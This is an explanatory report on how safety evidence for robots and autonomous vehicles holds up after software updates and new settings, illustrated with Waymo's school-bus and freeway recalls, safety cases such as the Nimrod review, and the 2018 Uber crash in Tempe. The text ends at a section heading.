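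ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, or ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It had reached committee consultation, an early stage. Novanta, a component maker involved in the work, writes in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion around mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For robots in homes and other service settings, a new edition of the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, was in its final approval phase.

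Jin (2026) reports in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* that a standard already exists for testing how legged robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. Its tests measure performance, so a robot could do well in them and still have no safe way to stop.

China is developing standards for humanoid robots quickly, though much of the work is still at the planning stage. Its market regulator approved six national standards in 2026, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). A draft plan sets a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The mandatory standards on electrical and mechanical safety, announced on 2 December with the one on ethics,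 were still project proposals, open for comment until 9 December.

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites about 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that no harmonised standard yet fully describes the safety of a walking humanoid. Manufacturers will therefore have no complete standard to follow when they show that their robots comply.

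## Whether test results carry over to new software, places and tasks

Even if a complete standard for humanoids existed, a robot would meet it with one version of its software, in one range of conditions and on one set of tasks. Manufacturers then update the software, sell the robot to new customers and give it new jobs. Anyone who still relies on the old results is assuming that nothing those results depended on has changed for the worse.

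Suppose a hospital robot has passed 1,000 braking tests, and an update then gives it a new voice. The braking results probably still hold, because the voice plays no part in braking. But if the voice and braking programs share a processor, the new voice program could delay the command to brake. A short test would show whether it does, and the hospital would not have to repeat the 1,000 braking tests.

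### Waymo and the stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and met a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month, which *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

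In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo, the cars already had features to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Tests of the older features before August could not have revealed this fault, because it arose from how those features worked with the new predictions.

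In October, Waymo's engineers found why the company's cars were illegally passing school buses, and Waymo updated the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, but no collisions. It filed a recall of the 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after the update was complete. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

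The Austin school district disagreed, calling the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required" in a complaint that GovTech quotes. The complaint described a Waymo passing a bus while a student was still in the road. The district documented 19 violations in all, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

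At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Tests of the November correction could all have passed without revealing this problem, unless they included the remote assistants and their mistakes.

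On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete. The regulator has kept the total confidential and has not concluded that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

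The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Suppose the regulator counted incidents over the 36 school weeks after that. The weekly rate fell by more than 60% if 60% of the incidents came later, but more than doubled if 90% did. Most incidents came after the fix in both cases, so outsiders need the counts and the mileage to judge it. Either way, the fix did not end the violations, and parents care more about those than about which fault caused them.

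### Running the old tests again

In regression testing, testers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that the robot still does what it did before. They also add a test for each fault that developers repair, so that they will notice if it returns in a later version. For the school buses, they might stage a scene in which the car appears to be blocking a stopped bus, and require the car to stay still until the stop arm folds in. Because the test checks whether the car moves, not why, it would also catch a car that moved off for another reason, provided that the test included the conditions that led it to move.

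With ordinary software, developers can save time by tracing which parts use the changed code and repeating only the tests that involve those parts. On a robot, this can miss problems because two programs may affect each other without either one calling the other, as with the hospital robot's voice and brakes.

Repeating every test after a software update still leaves gaps. A suite of 500 randomly chosen scenarios will probably miss a new fault that appears in one situation in 1,000. Results from an old suite also tend to be too good, because developers have fixed each failure it revealed and may have tuned the robot to those scenarios. If a robot usually but not always passes a scenario, a single pass before the update and a single failure after it may be due to chance.

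Testers can also compare the two versions directly. They feed the same recorded situations to both and look for differences in what each would do. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if it behaves differently there, so

p_new ≤ p_old + d

where p_new and p_old are the failure probabilities of the two versions and d is the probability that they behave differently. If both versions act alike in 30,000 situations drawn fairly from actual use, the rule of three puts d below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The new version's failure rate can then exceed the old one's by at most that much.

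Few updates would pass such a strict comparison, because two versions nearly always steer slightly differently. Someone has to decide which differences are harmless. Recordings also cannot show how other road users would react when the new version acts differently from the old one. If the new version starts to pull out a second earlier, a cyclist who waited in the recording might have swerved, and testers need a simulator or a track to find out.

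### Why retraining can change behaviour elsewhere

Learned components make it much harder to fix one fault without changing other behavior. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and the same weights affect its answers in many situations. Retraining adjusts the weights to correct mistakes on some examples, which can change the network's answers to others.

Suppose, for example, that a car adds up a score for each scene and stops if the score reaches 1. A flashing red light adds 0.8, a large yellow vehicle 0.1 and darkness 0.1. A school bus by day scores 0.9, so the car wrongly drives on. Developers then retrain the system on pictures of school buses. These pictures contain both the flashing light and the yellow vehicle, so a standard training step raises both weights equally, say by 0.15.

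| Scene | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with flashing lights, by day | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 (drives on) | 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.2 (stops) |
| Bicycle with a flashing rear light, at night | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 (drives on) | 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 (stops) |

The retrained car stops for school buses, but it now also stops in the road whenever it comes up behind a bicycle with a flashing light at night. Nobody intended to change how it treats bicycles, and a tester who repeated only the school-bus tests would miss the problem.

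In a real network, millions of weights interact, so nobody can tell from a change in the weights which scenes it will affect. Developers limit unintended changes by mixing old examples into the new training data or by keeping some of the weights fixed. These measures help in situations that are well represented in the old examples, but they give no assurance about situations that never appeared there. Testers should therefore treat a retrained network's behaviour as changed in every situation, even if the developers retrained it to repair a single fault.

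### Freeway lanes that were closed

Waymo expanded onto freeways, a new kind of place for its cars and one that its published comparison with human drivers leaves out. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had measures to make the cars more aware of closures. Those measures may have helped at closed ramps in Phoenix, but they did not prevent seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area from driving between cones into lanes under construction on 18 May. These cars had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to the recall report that NHTSA published.

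Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, shortly after freeway trips resumed.

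Rivers reports from the recall documents that Waymos had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it.

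California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the incidents came after restrictions and corrective action in May. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

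Waymo then filed its two November recalls, one over police hand signals and the other over closed freeway lanes. It had already corrected the software for the hand-signal recall. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy for the freeway recall, and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

Potter quotes a Waymo statement that called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept for eleven incidents of the same general kind in 40 days, after a recall intended to prevent them. Outsiders still cannot calculate how often the cars fail at a closure, because nobody has published how many closures they encountered. Eleven incidents would be a failure rate of about 0.1% if the cars encountered 10,000 closures, and 5.5% if they encountered 200.

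Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Ordinary driving would provide that proof slowly. At the October rate, the fleet had an incident about every 3.6 days. The whole fleet would need about 22 days of similar driving without an incident to show with 95% confidence that a new version had at least halved that rate. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If those cars cover a tenth of the fleet's earlier daily mileage, the test would take about seven months. It would take longer if incidents come in clusters, as they did on 5 and 9 November, because three cars entering the same closure are not three independent results.

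Testers can stage road closures much faster on a track. They would have to vary the cones, signs, lighting and traffic, and could still miss the arrangement a road crew sets up next month.

### What can be reused in a larger domain

A company that enlarges its robots' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are meant to work, can still use some of its earlier test results. Suppose a delivery robot has made 3,000 crossings by day without failure, which puts an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. The company now wants the robot to make a fifth of its crossings at night. If nothing about the day crossings changes, the company can keep those results and run 600 crossings at night. If none fails, the upper bound for the mixed service is again 0.1%.

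The calculation works because a completely new trial of 3,000 crossings, with a fifth of them at night, would also include 600 night crossings. The company doesn't have to run the other 2,400. It should also report that the bound is 0.5% for someone who only goes out at night.

This method requires the company to know which conditions are new. Darkness is easy to identify, but a move to another city changes many things at once, including junctions, signs, road crews and how people cross the street. Some results depend on few of these. Brake measurements on dry asphalt should hold in any city with similar asphalt and slopes, but measurements of how well the cameras recognise road signs may not.

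Insurers face the same question when they set a price for a robotaxi service in a new city. One established approach is a weighted average:

estimate = Z × (rate in this city) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere)

The weight Z given to a city's own record starts at zero and rises as that record grows. It rises faster if cities differ a lot from one another. Suppose a company has 0.4 injury crashes per million miles in a new city and 0.8 elsewhere. If Z is 0.25, the estimate for the new city is 0.7, because the rate elsewhere still gets three quarters of the weight.

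*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. The weight on a city's own record was between 0.12 and 0.46, so most of the estimate came from shared evidence, even in cities where Waymo had driven for years. Combining the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately.

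The method also gives more weight to evidence from similar places. It divides cities into cells about 460 metres across and compares their roads, land use, pedestrians and human crash history. Downtown Phoenix may then count as more similar to downtown Austin than to its own suburbs. This is sensible, but a model can only compare recorded features. According to the study's calculations, robotaxis would have to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could tell whether the method's learned measure of similarity predicts better than simpler ones.

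Crash rates borrowed from other places are useful for pricing insurance, where the average matters most, but they provide little evidence about hazards that those places did not have. For example, a car with an excellent record on the streets of four cities could still drive between the cones on the first closed freeway it encounters.

### Eighteen successes in twenty trials

Developers increasingly control robot arms with general-purpose learned policies. These are neural networks that turn camera images, and often a written instruction such as "put the mug in the sink", into movements. The same network may fold towels and load a dishwasher. Its developers cannot test every instruction a customer might give, so they test some and hope the results help predict how the robot will handle the rest.

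Before asking whether a result carries over to another task, testers need to know how much it establishes about the first one. Suppose a robot puts the mug in the sink in 18 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. To find the lower end, testers look for the success rate at which a robot would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time:

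190 p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20 p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.68

The three terms are the probabilities of 18, 19 and 20 successes. The upper end is about 0.99, the success rate at which 18 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The robot could therefore drop or misplace anywhere from just over one mug in a hundred to almost one in three. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side of 90% takes roughly 140 trials.

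Comparisons between versions are even less certain. If the old version succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the new one in 14, the new version may be no worse, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 24% of the time. With 50 trials each, the same success rates would mean 45 and 35 successes, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

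The people who run the trials can also influence the result. Someone who hopes the new version is better may place the mug a little closer to the gripper, or count a mug balanced on the edge of the sink as a success. In a blind trial, the testers do not know which version is running. They should also run the versions in random order, so that neither gets all the morning light or all the trials after the gripper has worn down.

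*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, in about 1,800 blind, randomised trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The researchers generally ran 50 real trials of each policy on each task, so a policy that succeeded in 90% of them probably had a true success rate between about 78% and 97%. Policies first trained on many tasks needed less data to learn new ones and performed better when the researchers changed conditions such as the lighting. This is good evidence that broad training helps a robot in changed conditions, but the better policy may still fail too often to use.

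In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence had two-armed robots on wheeled bases tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Performance improved as the number of training homes rose, and with about 100 it approached that of a policy trained in the test homes themselves. This suggests that a new kitchen need not be a large change for a robot trained in many others.

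The number of test homes matters as much as the number of trials, because trials in the same home share its layout and lighting. If a robot works well in ten randomly chosen homes, with 20 trials in each, up to 26% of homes could still be unsuitable, at 95% confidence.

Testers can draw a random sample of homes from a list of addresses, but no list contains everything people will ask a robot to do, so it is unclear what a random sample of tasks would be. Success with a mug probably carries over to a similar mug and may carry over to a glass. It is weak evidence that the robot can handle a full cup of coffee, which it must also keep level, or a knife, which could injure someone if the robot fails. Testers can break tasks into shared skills, such as grasping and placing, but success rates for the separate skills do not establish how often the robot will complete a whole task. Teaching the policy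 a new task usually means retraining it, so developers also have to repeat the tests of the old tasks.

### Whether evidence should restart after every change

A strict tester could avoid these difficulties by discarding all earlier results after every change. The August 2025 release strongly supports this position. It changed predictions about other road users, and someone listing the behaviours this might affect could easily have left out waiting for a school bus. They would then have been wrong to rely on the earlier results for school buses.

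But no test of rare harm could finish under this rule. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet would take about a year and a half to drive the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for deaths. The August release ran for about eleven weeks before its replacement began, and covered at most about 22 million miles. Even without a death, that distance could only have shown that the death rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, which is more than ten times the human rate. The rule would also penalize repairs, because a company would lose its whole record by correcting a known fault but keep it by leaving the fault in place.

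The alternative is to keep old evidence when there is a sound argument about what has changed. That argument should account for the chance that it is mistaken. Suppose a company has released 50 updates, and two of them introduced a serious new fault. By the same rule that gives a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of another success after n successes, the chance that the next update introduces such a fault is (2 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 6%. If such a fault makes failures ten times as common, the expected failure rate just after an update is about 1.5 times the old one. The old record remains useful, but the company should adjust the failure rate for this risk before quoting it, and regulators could ask for the update history used in the calculation.

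This second position is better for average rates and for physical properties such as braking, where a few new measurements can check the argument. It is much weaker for a particular behaviour that depends on a learned component, because arguing that the change was made elsewhere does little to show that the behaviour is unaffected. Testers should repeat the staged test of that behaviour with every release.

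Releasing an update gradually cannot replace those staged tests. Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks when it received the 12 school-bus citations, a rate of about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had first tried the August release on 5% of its cars, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles a week, and the company could have expected about one citation every twelve weeks. A few days of track tests with a parked school bus and a car that appeared to be in its way might have revealed the fault before any child encountered it.

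## Safety cases: combining test, proof and experience in one argument

A track test can establish that a car waits behind a stopped school bus, but someone must still decide whether the whole car is safe enough to release. In a safety case, developers write out the argument for that decision so that other people can check it. It has four main parts:

- Claim: a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot is acceptably safe for carrying medicines in this hospital".
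- Argument: the reasons why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.
- Evidence: the test results, proofs and records that support the smallest claims.
- Context: the use, place and software version that the claim covers.

Engineers often draw the case as a tree with the main claim at the top. In the most common notation, which Tim Kelly developed in 1998, they also mark every assumption, as Yan and colleagues explain. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that a claim specify how dependable the system should be, preferably as a number, and what the system assumes about its surroundings. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable on that rocket, but the system failed catastrophically when engineers reused the software on Ariane 5, where its assumptions no longer held.

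### A safety case for a hospital robot

Suppose a robot carries medicines along hospital corridors at up to 1 metre per second. Its maker divides the main claim according to the ways the robot could harm someone, such as running into people or blocking a bed on its way to emergency surgery.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot knows where everyone within 2.3 metres is, it will be standing still in any collision | A proof about its motion planning | The robot can brake at 1 m/s², and nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s |
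| It can brake at 1 m/s² | 200 measured stops on the hospital's floors | Tyres and floors stay in similar condition |
| It detects people within 2.3 metres | 600 staged approaches without a miss | Patients and staff resemble the people in the trials |
| It blocks an emergency bed less than once in 2,000 deliveries | 6,000 deliveries at another hospital without a blocked bed | The corridors are similarly busy, and staff there reported every blocked bed |

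The proof covers every position a person could be in, but it assumes that detection and braking work, so the maker needs tests of both. The operating record covers how porters, visitors and beds move around the robot on an ordinary day, which is hard to prove or to stage in a test. If the robot avoids blocking beds only because porters steer round it, the National Research Council's approach would treat the porters as part of the system, and the maker would need evidence of how reliably they steer round it.

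Setting out the case in this way also exposes weak evidence. By the rule of three, 600 approaches without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 0.5%. If the robot passes 500 people a day, it could fail to detect two or three of them. The maker needs either many more trials or a bumper that stops the robot on contact, which would need its own claim and evidence.

The safety case also assumes that the maker has thought of every kind of harm, but it does not cover infections that the robot's wheels might carry between wards.

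Yan and colleagues developed tools that automatically repeat the proofs and update the safety case when engineers change the model of the software. This prevents the safety case from relying on proofs about an old version of the model, but the tools cannot detect changes in the robot's environment, such as a hospital moving its emergency department.

### When different kinds of evidence corroborate each other

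Safety engineers typically deal with uncertainty by using a breadth of evidence, as Simon Burton explains in a University of York post. This works best when the methods have different weaknesses. Suppose a simulation campaign and a physical trial would each miss 10% of serious flaws. If they miss flaws independently, together they will miss only 1%. But if half of each method's misses have the same cause, such as testing only with people who walk, together they will miss about 5%. Adding a third method with the same gap would hardly reduce that figure, whereas three independent methods that each miss 10% would together miss only 0.1%.

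The hospital robot's evidence could have such a gap. The proof assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second. The tests and the operating record depend on much the same assumption if everyone in the staged approaches walked and the other hospital had no emergency department. All the evidence would then be consistent, but none of it would cover a resuscitation team running at 3 metres per second, which the robot would need to detect from 3.9 metres away.

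Developers can look for this problem by listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and checking which ones recur.

Methods corroborate each other better when the results of one can correct another. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that hands table legs to a person assembling a table. The robot should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are all right. Researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used results from each method to improve the models or requirements of the others. For example, if an experiment showed that people often look away just before they take the leg, the researchers could correct the model and repeat the proof. The workshop report lists extending this approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

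### Evidence for robots in orbit and under water

The same workshop report compares the evidence for its other case studies, including the robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers began verifying the arm's software after it had been written. Their requirements included where the gripper touches the debris and how hard it grips. Runtime monitors detected the faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. This supports the claim that the monitors catch those kinds of fault, which is much narrower than the claim that the arm is safe.

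The report names two remaining gaps: how to assure a system after it has been built, and how to carry results over from simulation to hardware. The first is a general problem, and the National Research Council warned that building a safety case after the software is complete is usually not feasible, because the need for evidence should influence the design from the start.

Another case study is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. It has no satellite positioning, communicates poorly with the surface and senses its surroundings with sonar. Its engineers drew each hazard at the centre of a "bow-tie" diagram, with causes on one side and consequences on the other, and used Kelly's notation to break down the mission's goal. They verified aspects of the neural network that interprets the sonar images, ran simulations, and used reachability analysis during operation to calculate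 where the vehicle might go.

But the engineers only partly know how the water will move the vehicle. If they assume too weak a current in both the simulation and the reachability analysis, the two results may match and both be wrong. The report lists uncertainty about the environment and the vehicle's limited ability to observe it as open problems.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's release criteria

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, the case should include the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. The standard gives guidance on testing, safety culture and whether developers can trust their software tools. Its long lists of topics to address can help a team notice hazards it has overlooked. But it sets no minimum mileage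 or maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it and still make only a modest safety claim.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Waymo's Francesca Favarò and colleagues, sets out twelve criteria for approving new driving software, based on the company's experience. They cover engineering concerns, such as system safety and cybersecurity, as well as safety in the field after release. They also cover driving, including collision avoidance in tests, predicted collision risk, obedience to traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and whether the vehicle gets stuck or obstructs traffic.

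These criteria cover more than crash rates, and several concern the kinds of problem that Waymo's cars later had. But Waymo did not publish the pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the criteria are. The list included obeying traffic rules, yet about three months later Waymo released the software that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses.

### What the United Nations regulation requires

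The United Nations rules on automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, require a safety case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists submission of a valid safety case among the draft's requirements, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the adopted regulation as built around one. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

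Whether a company has to comply depends on where it sells its vehicles. The forum adopted the rules in two forms:

- UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in countries that apply it, which are expected to include Japan and the members of the European Union. An approval authority reviews the safety case, and other participating countries accept its decision.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which decide separately whether to put it into national law.

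*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News) reports that the secretary of the UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, whereas UN News reported that they would do so within about a month of adoption. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so it would not apply to the hospital robot.

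The rules set no numerical performance thresholds, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This lets authorities consider evidence that no standard test would capture. It also means two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case, and a vehicle approved by the more lenient one could be sold in the other's country.

Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. In September, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessment. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. A developer cannot easily divide the safety case for such a system into separate claims about detection and planning, as the hospital robot's maker did.

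### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to confirm a conclusion they have already reached. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "an accident waiting to happen" in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013).

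The Nimrod's safety case was completed only eighteen months before the aircraft was lost. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Haddon-Cave Review found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a "tick-box" exercise, according to the review as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

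Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than people thought. By the rule of three, even 30 years without a fatal fire would be compatible with a fleet that has one every ten years on average. The record should have been one piece of evidence among several, but it discouraged people from looking for the danger and from taking the other evidence seriously. A robot company with millions of safe miles could make the same mistake.

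In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He listed faults including obscure language, prior assumptions of safety and too little input from the people who operate the equipment. The review recommended the name "Risk Cases" instead, which would remind authors to look for dangers. Lord Cullen had earlier written, in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

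### How a safety case can be proved wrong

Defenders of safety cases reply that developers can write them so that errors are easier to find. One way is to record the strongest objections to each claim, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call "defeaters" in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). For the hospital robot, one defeater is that staff sometimes run. The maker could answer it by extending the detection distance to 3.9 metres or by limiting the robot to just under 0.6 metres per second. If it does neither, the objection stays in the case, and the hospital can see it before buying the robot.

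Independent reviewers can raise objections that the developers have missed or would rather leave out. Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". Independent review is particularly important in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

But the Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. So reviewers also need enough time, access to the data and the power to demand further tests. The UN rules give authorities the power to demand tests. The National Research Council suggests that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. By that standard, a case that is too long or obscure for outsiders to check is defective.

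Developers can also choose indicators to watch after release and decide in advance which results would count against a claim. Suppose the hospital robot makes 3,000 deliveries a month. If it blocks an emergency bed once in 2,000 deliveries, as its maker claims, the hospital should expect an average of 1.5 blocked beds a month. Five or more would occur in about 2% of months, so the maker could agree to withdraw the claim if that happens. If the true rate were four times as high, the robot would block five or more beds in about 71% of months.

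Because deaths are rare, developers also watch for earlier signs of danger. The European Commission tested several such indicators on data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, comparing the distance to the vehicle in front would distinguish a crash from a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This measure is useful for rear-end collisions, but it would give no warning that a car was about to drive into floodwater.

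An indicator is most useful if everyone knows its limit before the results come in. If Waymo had published how many more school-bus violations would show that its fixes were insufficient, it could have settled its dispute with the Austin school district by counting them.

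## Who has been held to account when a tested robot did harm

An indicator with an agreed limit can show that a safety claim was wrong, but not who is accountable for the harm. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors won a conviction against the safety driver but did not charge the company. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company paid fines for how it had reported the crash, not for how the car had behaved.

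### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system was heading through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles per hour. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the events from the car's data:

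| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Predicted that it would stay still or drive along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted the same two things in turn |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
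| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed its classification, so it never detected her steady movement across the road. Uber had also made no provision for pedestrians who intend to cross outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

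This situation was foreseeable. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians who did the same. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but those trips were poor evidence that the software could handle the route alone, because an operator was there to step in whenever it could not.

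### Suppressed braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation requiring the car to brake harder than 7 m/s², or its deceleration to increase faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car could still avoid the collision after the pause, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it slowed gradually and sounded an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

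Without the pause, the car would have started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency. The recorded speeds imply that it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 miles per hour, even braking as hard as its limits allowed, because the braking would have built up so slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 miles per hour.

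The failure to predict her path mattered more. By September 2018, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, that version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is a good regression test for this crash, but it cannot show how the new version would respond to other pedestrians.

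The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give priority to one system if both sent commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham, a British research centre, replicated the crash on a track with a dummy and found that a standard car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on brake priority so that both systems could run together.

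### What investigators found at Uber

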